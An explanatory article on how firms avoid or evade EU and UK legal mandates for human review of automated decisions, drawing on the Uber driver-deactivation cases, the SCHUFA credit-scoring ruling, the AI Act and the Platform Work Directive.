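# Regulatory arbitrage and jurisdictional leakage in mandated human oversight of AI

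## What oversight mandates require and how firms get out of them

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies to it while its substance stays the same. In artificial intelligence (AI) regulation, much of it concerns oversight mandates, which are legal duties to have a person review, approve or be able to override a decision that software makes or shapes. Lawmakers have written such duties for lending, hiring and health insurance, among other fields. To avoid paying for a reviewer, a firm can describe its software as a mere aid to human judgment, split the decision with another company, or move it to a country without the duty. If the same activity then grows outside the rule, the rule loses part of its effect, which is known as leakage.

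Suppose a person applies online for a €5,000 loan, and a scoring model predicts default and rejects the application within seconds. Without a mandate, the process ends there. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires more wherever the assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing of personal data. The lender must tell the rejected applicant about the automated processing and the right to a human assessment. The applicant can then demand an explanation of the logic behind the result, respond to it, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply from 20 November 2026, according to *Consumer credits* (2023), the European Parliament's summary of the directive.

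The directive's article on creditworthiness makes the lender responsible for the review but sets no qualifications for the person who does it. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI systems, does set them. It classifies software that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as the leasing industry's federation Leaseurope notes, and requires the overseer of a high-risk system to have competence, training and authority. Employing such people costs the lender money. In an invented example, if an employee costs €36 an hour and spends five minutes on each file, one review costs €3 and half a million reviews cost €1.5 million.

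### Two designs of mandate

The older design restricts decisions made without human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right against decisions that affect them legally, or in a similarly significant way, and are "based solely on automated processing" (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR*). A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on contract or consent must offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

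Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition or a right that the affected person has to exercise. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) set out both readings in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. A lender would have to comply with a prohibition from the first application onward, but would have to act on a right only when an applicant invoked it, and many rejected applicants never will. The EU's Court of Justice took the prohibition view in 2023.

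The European Commission has since proposed to rewrite the article, but the old wording still applies for now. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, read the proposal as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft among the member states left that change out. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. Negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

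That wording depends heavily on "solely", which lawyers call a trigger because it decides whether the mandate applies at all. A firm can exploit it by putting a person somewhere in the process and saying that the decision is no longer solely automated. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guidance, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". On a literal reading, a single click by a clerk would be enough to take a decision outside that description.

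Britain closed some of this gap in 2025. Its reformed law defines "based solely" as "without meaningful human involvement", according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Meaningful involvement means review by someone with the authority, competence, information and time to change the decision, so token review does not count. But the reform also loosened the rule by letting British firms take most significant automated decisions on nearly any lawful basis, provided they offer safeguards such as human intervention on request.

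The AI Act instead lists high-risk uses of AI and requires firms to build and run those systems under human oversight, whether or not a person takes the final decision. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", support them, keep logs for at least six months, and tell the people affected that it is using such a system on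 them. These duties begin in December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses.

Article 14 requires people to check every decision in only one case. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system (one that recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces), two competent people must each confirm it, with exceptions for police and border work. For everything else, oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks". A lender might argue that one trained employee who watches thousands of rejections on a screen and can halt the model is enough. A regulator might well disagree, but the text does not settle the question.

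Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act instead requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a firm that wants to avoid this requirement has to get its system off the high-risk list or outside the Act altogether.

### The ways out

The easiest way out is recharacterization, in which a firm presents an automated decision as one that a person makes with software's help. The law firm Ropes & Gray gives the example of a recruitment tool that screens 500 CVs overnight and hands its top ten to a manager, who glances at the list and invites all ten. Ropes & Gray thinks this is probably an automated decision under both EU and British rules, because nobody considered the 490 candidates the tool dropped. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, found many employers in roughly this position, believing they were using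 "decision support" while their tools decided alone. Some firms seem to have recharacterized their decisions without planning to, which matters when judging the practice. This happens as a tool gains functions and staff get used to agreeing with it, until no person is making the decision.

Two companies can also split a decision, so that one calculates a score, the other acts on it, and each says the other is responsible. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this finger-pointing and cites a precedent from data protection, where Microsoft answered students' requests for information about their data by arguing that the school was responsible. The AI Act places the heavier duties on providers, which gives them a reason to define a product's intended use narrowly. A customer that uses the product for something else may then legally become the provider. The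 customer can adjust a model through written prompts instead of retraining it, and argue that it made no "substantial modification" and so took on none of the provider's duties.

Relocation means moving the decision, the contract or the deciding company to a jurisdiction without the mandate. Yew and colleagues describe a version that also uses recharacterization. The firm runs the model outside the EU and sends its output to an employee there, and only the employee's decision reaches the European customer. The firm could then claim that no AI output was "used in the Union", which is one of the conditions that bring a foreign company under the Act. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the Act to foreign firms whose output is "intended to be used in the Union", expressly to prevent circumvention. Lawyers call this extraterritorial reach, the application of a law to conduct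 or companies outside the jurisdiction that made it.

A firm may instead stay where it is and buy the decision, or the system behind it, from an offshore provider that the home regulator can hardly inspect or fine. One American case suggests that offshore servers alone are a weak defence. When users sued Google under Illinois's biometric data law, the company argued that the relevant conduct had happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, noting that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

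These moves range from lawful avoidance to illegal evasion. A lender that replaces its machine-learning model with a scorecard of fixed rules written by its staff is practising avoidance. It has a good claim to be outside the AI Act, whose preamble excludes systems that only execute rules set by people, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies because a fixed scorecard is automated processing. A firm that certifies a human review that never took place is practising evasion, because it is breaking the law and hiding it. An offshore provider that ignores a law that plainly covers it is also evading, however small the chance that anyone will collect the fine. Yew and colleagues use the word "avoision" for conduct between the two, which keeps to the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and saves the firm money. Most splitting and much relocation fall into this category until a court rules on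 them. The status of token review depends on the wording of the trigger. A firm can at least argue that token review is lawful where the law says only "solely", but it is a breach where the law requires meaningful involvement.

### Scope, exemptions and categories

Yew and colleagues sort the possible moves against the AI Act into three tiers, according to how much of the Act the firm escapes.

In the top tier, the firm arranges matters so that the Act does not apply at all. The foreign employee in the middle belongs here, and so does what the paper calls a human veneer, a person placed on top of an AI system so that the whole no longer counts as "machine-based" or autonomous. The paper's precedent is that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities that the definition did not cover. The veneer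 argument looks weak under the AI Act, though, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that generate recommendations, and Article 14 specifically mentions systems that inform decisions "to be taken by natural persons". The underlying worry is sounder, because people over-rely on machine advice, and a system that did fall out of scope would escape the Act's safeguards against over-reliance.

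In the next tier, the firm accepts that the Act applies but claims an exemption for scientific research or open-source software. Japan did something similar under the international whaling rules, killing about 330 whales a year in the name of research. This tier probably matters least for decisions about people, because the open-source exemption does not cover high-risk systems and a lender would struggle to show that it screens loan applicants for the "sole purpose" of science.

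In the last tier, a firm remains subject to the Act but places its system in a more lightly regulated category. Chrysler did something similar when it designed a 2001 car to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. An AI company might sell a general-purpose model that is useful in schools instead of an education system, which would be high-risk. A provider might also state a narrow intended use or try to use the Act's exemption for systems that only assist a human decision.

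Yew and colleagues report little documented avoidance of the AI Act so far, and they argue largely from precedents in other fields. They add that no court had yet interpreted the Act and that some of the avoidance strategies they describe may prove implausible. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way, because the high-risk duties have not begun to apply and any avoidance so far would have been in anticipation of them. The precedents support the largely undisputed point that companies respond to definitions when enough money is at stake, but they don't show how many would do so here.

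### When escape pays

A simple inequality helps with that question. Escape pays when

n·c > K + p·F

where n is the number of decisions that need review, c the cost of each review, K the cost of escaping (lawyers, new contracts, a new office), p the chance of a sanction and F the penalty. The left side is what the firm saves. The right side is what it should expect to pay.

Suppose a lender makes 500,000 decisions a year and human review costs €3 per decision. Avoiding the oversight mandate would save it €1.5 million a year in reviews. If avoidance costs €200,000 and the penalty is €10 million, the lender expects to gain when it puts its chance of a sanction that year below (1,500,000 − 200,000) ÷ 10,000,000, or 13%. Doubling the penalty lowers that threshold to 6.5%.

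A firm's incentive to escape a mandate depends on its size. A lender with 50,000 decisions would save only €150,000, less than the cost of escaping, so it should comply even if no regulator ever checks. The incentive also depends on how the mandate is designed. If review happens only on request, as under the consumer credit directive, and 2% of the large lender's cases lead to a review, then n is 10,000 and the saving is €30,000. Few firms would restructure for that amount, but the other 98% of cases get no review.

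The inequality also shows when fines work. Token review costs almost nothing to set up, so only the expected fine, p·F, deters a firm from it, and a regulator can raise that with inspections or larger penalties. When a firm avoids the mandate lawfully, p is close to zero, so even a tenfold increase in the fine has almost no effect, and lawmakers have to redraft the trigger instead.

Real firms will not have exact values for these variables. Under the AI Act, the left side also includes a fixed cost, because providers have to build oversight and other requirements into the product. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems, or as much as 17% on top of development costs, but these are upper figures for complying with the whole Act, not just its human oversight rules. They compare these costs with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue, but that maximum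 applies to the Act's banned practices, and the maximum for breaching the oversight duties is lower. F should also include bad publicity and the cost of redoing decisions, and c should be net of whatever the firm gains when a reviewer catches a mistake, since a lender that wrongly rejects good customers also loses money.

### Gaps, leaks and ordinary business

A decision may go unreviewed because of a coverage gap or because of leakage. A coverage gap is activity that a mandate never reached, whatever firms do in response to it. Leakage occurs when activity shrinks or changes form under a rule and grows outside it in response. Both can arise under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July. It exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin unless their design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities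 must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps using its old scoring model is in a coverage gap. A lender that rushes a model out in November 2027, before the duties begin, or refuses to improve one for fear of losing the exemption, is responding to the rule. The two cases may look identical from outside, but anyone estimating a leakage rate, the share of a rule's effect that growth elsewhere offsets, has to separate them first.

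Firms often relocate work or redesign systems for reasons unrelated to oversight mandates. Banks send back-office work abroad because wages are lower there. Small lenders buy scores from specialists who have more data, and a company may replace an opaque model with a simple scorecard because its staff could not explain the old one. A bank that moved its loan processing overseas in 2015 was not avoiding a 2024 AI law. Yew and colleagues, though critical of loopholes, concede that exploiting one can sometimes produce useful innovation.

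Some mandates also cost more than the harm they prevent. In the invented example of 500,000 reviews costing €1.5 million, each correction costs €300 if reviewers correct one decision in a hundred, which seems a fair price for fixing a wrongly refused loan. If they defer to the machine and correct one in ten thousand, each correction costs €30,000, yet the consumer credit directive covers even loans of under €200. EU lawmakers acknowledge in the preamble to the July amendment that the burden of the AI Act turned out "heavier than expected", but they blame late technical standards and slow national authorities, not human review.

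*AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) argues that competition over AI forces governments and companies to trade the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation, in which each jurisdiction has its own rules and firms must satisfy them all. Groups of countries with similar interests may harmonise their laws to escape this trade-off, but Lancieri expects the high stakes to make that harder.

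## Uber's driver deactivations and the claim of human review

Uber has argued for years with European drivers and regulators about whether its staff or its software deactivated drivers' accounts. Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it did not apply if employees really examined each case before deactivation.

Drivers can reach Uber's passengers only through the app, so they lose that income as soon as Uber deactivates their account. Uber's systems flagged drivers mainly for suspected fraud and low passenger ratings. The company's claim of human review was most detailed for the fraud cases, which were also the first to reach the courts.

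### A risk team in Kraków

Uber told the Dutch courts that its software only flagged possible fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a program called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and two members of an operational risk team in Kraków, Poland, then made the final decision. Internal protocols required these employees to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

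The Amsterdam District Court accepted this account in March 2021. Uber had accused some drivers of posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees, and others of manipulating the app to spot expensive rides before accepting them (van Helden, 2021, *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*). Two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated a driver. The court called this "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim.

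The court did not have to check whether the team worked that way in practice. Under Dutch civil procedure, a statement counts as proven if the other side does not contest it, and the drivers had not contested Uber's description, as Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) point out in *The Ola & Uber judgments*. They thought the case clear-cut because a whole team had taken the decisions, but they also noted European guidance that a decision still counts as fully automated if employees rubber-stamp it. A default judgment in a separate case that year had favoured the drivers because Uber did not appear, leaving their account unopposed.

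A related ruling in March 2021 shows that Article 22 applies only if a decision has a significant effect on the person as well as being solely automated. Drivers had also challenged Uber's system for matching them with passengers, and the court found that its effect on them was not significant enough. Ola, a rival app, used an automated system to deduct money from drivers for rides classed as invalid. The court found those deductions significant, so Ola had to explain the main criteria behind them. A platform can therefore argue that Article 22 does not apply either because a person made the decision or because its effect on the driver was too small.

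The drivers in the fraud case appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked harder at what had happened in Kraków. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, a summary of the judgment, shows what the judges looked for and did not find:

- anything showing that the investigation in each case was "much more than a purely symbolic act"
- an example of a driver whom the risk team had contacted after the first warning and temporary block
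- a figure for how often the team made such contact
- a case in which the conversation had then settled whether the driver could stay.

The drivers said they had lost their accounts without any personal contact and that nobody had heard their side. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), from the EU's agency for research on working conditions, reports that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence and found the reviews symbolic. However, the court's finding was that Uber had failed to show its staff did real work on these cases, which doesn't establish that they did none.

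### Telling a real review from a token one

The gaps in Uber's evidence suggest a test for any firm that says a person reviewed its automated decisions. The firm should be able to produce a record, made at the time, of what the reviewer in the disputed case looked at besides the software's flag. A written protocol is not enough, because it describes only what staff should do. The firm should also be able to show that the reviewer heard from the affected person before the decision became final.

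This second requirement needs some flexibility. A location log may settle a fraud case without a conversation, and a warning might give a real fraudster time to hide the evidence. But a reviewer who never contacts anyone, in any kind of case, relies entirely on the company's existing records and seems unlikely to discover an innocent explanation.

The firm should also say how often its reviewers reject the software's conclusion. The Dutch data protection authority took a similar position in draft guidance in March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Under the draft, reviewers must have real authority to overrule an algorithm and must use it when a case calls for it.

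A little arithmetic shows what a rejection count can reveal. Suppose a share q of the flags is wrong, and an attentive reviewer spots a wrong flag with probability d. If the cases are independent, the chance that n reviews produce no rejection at all is

(1 − q·d)^n

If 5% of flags are wrong and the reviewer catches half of those, the chance of 200 confirmations in a row is about 0.6%. A firm with such a record has either unusually accurate software or staff who are not really reviewing. The record alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, and a firm could manipulate it by telling reviewers to overturn a few cases. A regulator could test the reviewers better by adding flags it knows to be false to their queue.

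Deactivation software may not usually be that accurate. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that nearly a third of platform workers surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey, by the campaign group Human Rights Watch, relies on self-reports and covers a different labour market, so it cannot give an error rate for Uber's fraud flags in Europe. If the true rate were anywhere near half, however, a real review would often reject flags.

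Because Uber lost on human review, it had to disclose some information it wanted to keep secret. The appeal court largely granted the drivers' requests for information in three judgments on Uber and Ola that day, according to Metikoš (2023) in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*. Uber had to disclose the factors behind its decisions and their relative weight, according to ADCU, the drivers' union behind the case, in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judges rejected Uber's argument that these were trade secrets.

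Uber then failed to comply for two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed €4,000 for each day of delay, or €584,000 so far. That total covers 146 days. At this rate, a year of refusal would cost €1.46 million, which a large company might willingly pay if it thinks publishing its fraud rules would help people evade them.

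### The fine of 2026

The regulator's case began separately in France. In 2020, the human rights group Ligue des droits de l'Homme took complaints from 171 Uber drivers to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, and it added to the complaint in 2021. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's prohibition on fully automated decisions and had told drivers too little about them. It also found that Uber had since stopped, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) specifies that the finding covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. The Dutch authority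 saw a "complete absence of human intervention" in all of them.

The appeal court found no proof that the investigations Uber said its employees had carried out in fraud cases were more than symbolic, whereas the regulator found that no employee took part at all in the decisions it examined. Permanent deactivation for fraud, the decision that the Kraków team supposedly made, is not on the CNIL's list. The fine therefore does not settle whether that team did real work, and the 2023 judgment is not evidence about decisions based on low ratings.

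Uber said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never made them permanent without human review, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The Dutch regulator's finding on fraud is compatible with this because it concerns only the temporary block. But the regulator also says that computers permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings. Uber disputes this, saying it has never automated a permanent deactivation. The records that would have helped Uber in 2023 would also help it here, if they exist.

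Uber also objects that the authority examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago" (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). Discontinuing the policies does not undo any breach they caused, although it may be a reason for a smaller fine.

Uber's complaint about the size of the fine is stronger. The company says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. Divided among those drivers alone, the fine comes to about €6.5 million each. But the figure of 126 covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it appears to leave out temporary suspensions, which may have been far more numerous. The Dutch authority has not published its own count.

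The authority did not start from the number of drivers when it set the fine. The maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, so Uber's 2025 turnover of about €44.5 billion allows a fine of up to €1.78 billion. PPC Land calculates that the authority imposed roughly 46% of that maximum. The only larger GDPR fine is the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

Uber has appealed, and as of early October 2026 no court had made a final decision. The appeal may well succeed in part. PPC Land cites an analysis finding that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is still being contested. One court sent Amazon's €746 million fine back to the regulator in Luxembourg.

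### Proof, delay and the choice of regulator

The contrast between 2021 and 2023 shows how much the burden of proof matters. Drivers cannot see what happens in an office in Kraków. If they have to prove that nobody reviewed their cases, then p, the chance of a sanction in the escape condition, is close to zero for a firm with a well-written protocol. If the firm has to prove that a review took place, it needs a record of each one. Keeping honest records requires doing the reviews, which removes most of the saving from token review.

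Uber probably was not trying to save reviewers' wages in the ratings cases. If an employee costing €36 an hour, as in the earlier invented example, had spent a full hour on each of the 126 drivers in Uber's own figure, the review would have cost about €4,500 for the year. Automating these decisions to avoid an oversight mandate would therefore have saved Uber almost nothing. If the regulator is right that the decisions were automated, which Uber denies, carelessness seems a likelier explanation.

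The temporary blocks are harder to judge. By automating them, the company probably gained more from acting quickly than from saving on reviewers' wages, since waiting for a reviewer lets a suspected fraud continue for longer. That is an ordinary business reason to automate, but a driver can still lose several days' income to a mistake, and the Dutch authority evidently thought such a loss serious enough for Article 22 to apply.

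The penalty came six years after the complaint and four years after the conduct ended. A long delay usually weakens a deterrent. If a company discounts future costs at 8% a year, a fine due in six years has a present value of about 63% of its face value. However, the authority calculated this fine from Uber's 2025 turnover. Under this method, if a company's turnover grows faster than the 8% discount rate, delay increases the fine's present value.

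The delay was worse for the drivers, because the fine does not compensate them. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. If it succeeds, Uber will have to pay more, but some drivers will have waited most of a decade.

Cooperation between countries took part of the time. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, a company that operates in several EU states deals mainly with one lead authority, in the state where it has its main establishment. Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the CNIL passed the French complaint to the Dutch authority, which investigated. The CNIL worked with it on the checks, the evidence and the draft decision.

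The same complaint, which drivers in one country made to an authority that could not lead the case itself, led to two earlier fines: €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data to the United States. The Dutch investigation into those transfers began in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. Uber is also contesting both earlier fines. The three fines total about €1.125 billion.

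Under this arrangement, a company cannot escape the GDPR by moving between member states, because the same law applies in all of them and the lead authority's decision can cover drivers across the EU. But the company can influence which authority leads by choosing where to put its headquarters. It might look for a country whose regulator is slow, short of staff or reluctant to fine. The Dutch authority has now fined Uber four times, although its record could have made the Netherlands look like a good choice. According to figures in PPC Land's report, it imposed fines in only 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023. A low average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a large company facing a well-organised complaint.

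Uber's Amsterdam headquarters also brought it lawsuits from drivers in other countries. The Dutch company Uber B.V. owns the app, as van Helden explains, so British drivers asserted their data rights against it in court in Amsterdam. Some were preparing for employment cases in Britain. Sending the review work to Poland gave Uber no legal advantage, because the appeal court examined what the reviewers had done, regardless of where they worked.

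### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024 the EU adopted a different kind of mandate for this sector, the Platform Work Directive, which covers the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Much of it concerns employment status, and it presumes that people are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise. It also regulates the software that manages them. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, it allows only a human to decide to suspend or fire a worker.

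This changes the trigger from how the firm made the decision, as in Article 22 of the GDPR, to how the decision affects the worker. A person must make any decision to suspend a worker, and a platform cannot avoid this requirement by calling its software an aid or by saying that the suspension was too short to matter. An automatic block after a fraud flag, which Uber defends as usually brief, would be a breach however accurate the software was.

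Workers can also get human review of significant decisions and contest them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026). But a survey by the Dutch authority found that nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. Requiring a person to make the decision in the first place also protects workers who don't know they can ask.

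A platform could still use token review, paying an employee to approve a hundred suspensions an hour and claiming that a human made each decision. The questions that Uber could not answer in 2023 would still be the right ones to ask. A platform could also leave a worker's account open but send it less work, and a court would then have to decide whether the effect was as serious as a suspension. In a similar case in 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo because its system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even through illness or a strike.

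The directive leaves less room for relocation, at least for taxis and deliveries, because the driver has to be in the same city as the customer. Platforms must declare work in the country where people carry it out, including in cross-border cases. Szabová (2026) reports in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the Czech draft law would make platforms register with the national labour inspectorate regardless of where they are incorporated. Translation and other online work could move more easily, since a platform can give the same job to someone outside the EU.

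Most of the EU has yet to apply these rules in full. Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that all but four member states missed the deadline. Haász (2026) listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, a Hungarian-language article on the same count. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws that gave platform workers employment status. About ten more states had finished consultations or published plans.

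The four do not include the Netherlands, where Uber has its European headquarters, or France, where the 171 drivers complained. France was still drafting its law, and its labour minister had said it would be late. On the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Germany's government was considering banning platforms from using subcontractors, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Such a ban would prevent one way of splitting decisions, in which a platform scores the couriers and a smaller company dismisses them.

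These delays leave a coverage gap, because platforms in those countries can still argue under the GDPR that their decisions are not "solely" automated. That defence may become easier under the European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22. PPC Land notes that the rewrite would let a company automate a decision even where a person could have taken it, and that the case against Uber would then have looked different.

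The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that miss such deadlines, but the Commission would first have to open proceedings against them. In 2025 the court ordered Germany to pay €34 million over a late law on whistle-blowers.

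## SCHUFA's credit scores and decisions split between two firms

Uber ran its fraud software and was responsible for the team that checked the results, so judges could ask one company for all the evidence. In consumer lending, two companies often divide this work. A credit bureau calculates a score and says it makes no decision. A lender refuses the loan and says an employee made the decision after considering the score and other information. If both are right, neither has made a decision based "solely" on automated processing, and Article 22 of the GDPR applies to neither.

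The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) examined this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a private company that sells German businesses information about consumers' creditworthiness. According to the judgment, a lender turned down a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough outline of its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

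OQ complained to Hesse's data protection commissioner in October 2018, and the commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. The CJEU ruled on 7 December 2023.

The split also made the refusal hard to explain. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision about them. SCHUFA knew the logic but said it had made no decision, while the lender that made the decision generally would not know how SCHUFA calculated its scores.

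### Why the score counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR requires a "decision" that is fully automated and has a significant effect, but the GDPR does not define "decision". The CJEU read the word broadly, partly because a recital includes measures that evaluate a person, and held that it could cover calculating a credit score. Nobody disputed that software produced the score.

The effect on OQ was less obvious, because a score affects no one until a lender uses it. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. It concluded that a bureau itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if its customer "draws strongly" on that score when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The court thus treated the bureau's automated scoring and the effect of the lender's response as parts of one decision.

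The CJEU declined to treat SCHUFA's score as a preparatory step and the lender's refusal as the only decision. The text allowed that reading, but the court rejected it because it would create "a risk of circumventing Article 22". Under that reading, a bank could automate its refusals by buying scores from a bureau instead of calculating them itself, and applicants would lose their protection even though software still decided their cases.

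SCHUFA dates from 1927 and was not set up to avoid the GDPR, so the split between scoring and decision-making was at first a gap in the law's coverage rather than deliberate circumvention. The court's argument doesn't depend on motive, because a narrow reading of the GDPR would have let other firms copy the arrangement deliberately.

The bureau, and not just the lender, must therefore comply with Article 22, as Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. It may produce such scores only under one of the article's exceptions, such as authorisation by law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's law on scoring was enough, because it regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to Wiesbaden, according to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*. The CJEU added that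 a national law must include safeguards, such as a right to human intervention, and may not fix in advance how to balance a company's interests against a person's rights.

### What "draws strongly" leaves open

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counts as a decision because of the Wiesbaden court's finding about how banks use it. The CJEU gave no threshold for how strongly a lender must draw on the score. A lender that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, but if it refuses 60, a court could rule either way.

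Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure. Suppose a lender refuses 95 of 100 low-scoring applicants. Many of them may also have low incomes and other debts, so the lender might have refused most of them without seeing the score. A better test would be to replace the low scores in the same 100 files with good ones and have the lender decide again. If 80 of the 95 refusals become approvals, the score was decisive in those 80 cases, but if only five do, it added little.

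An applicant cannot run that test, because she sees only her own refusal. The bureau has the scores but not the lender's files, and the lender has little reason to volunteer them, since they might show that its employees merely follow the score. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, which should help an applicant who sues. But a bureau can't demonstrate how lenders make decisions unless they give it their records. A regulator with power over both companies is much better placed to find out.

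A bureau's legal position can also vary between customers. A bank may reject everyone below a certain score, while a landlord considers the same score alongside payslips and references. On the CJEU's reasoning, the bureau makes an automated decision when it supplies the score to the bank but perhaps not when it supplies it to the landlord, although it does the same thing for both.

This gives a bureau an obvious reason to ask its customers to declare in their contracts that they do not rely heavily on the score. After the judgment, SCHUFA said its customers generally considered the score important but not usually the only deciding factor. But a lender can draw strongly on a score without treating it as the only factor. A contractual declaration, like Uber's written protocol, is also weak evidence of what employees do.

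A lender could also rely less on the bureau by feeding the score into its own model, together with income, rent and account history. If the score became one of twenty inputs, the bureau might fall outside Article 22, but the lender would fall within it because its own model would now refuse applicants automatically. To avoid Article 22, the lender would have to add an employee to review the decisions, and the outcome would again depend on whether that review was real.

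The CJEU's reasoning might also cover this case. If a bureau's score is a decision because a bank draws strongly on it, the output of a bank's own model could be one when an employee draws strongly on it. Hamburg's data protection commissioner took a similar view on the day of the judgment and applied its logic to AI systems that prepare decisions, as reported in DataGuidance's *HmbBfDI discusses impact of CJEU's credit scoring decision on AI*. On this reading, a firm could no longer avoid Article 22 through token review.

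But the CJEU described the risk of circumvention in a case with "three stakeholders", where dividing the scoring and the decision between two firms kept the explanation from the applicant. A bank that builds and runs its own model has the explanation, so it could argue that this reason for a broad reading does not apply. The Dutch cases against Uber and Ola give the wider view some support. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) lists calculating drivers' "fraud probability scores" among the processes that the Amsterdam appeal court treated as automated decisions in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling.

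SCHUFA has since designed a simpler score with twelve criteria, which consumers can calculate themselves. This makes errors easier to spot but does not change how much weight a lender gives the score. In February 2024 the German government proposed a new scoring provision to replace the doubtful one, but its coalition collapsed that November before parliament passed the bill.

### Finding out what a score did

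A later Austrian case made it easier to get an explanation from a credit bureau. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by the bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the bureau had reached its result. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data.

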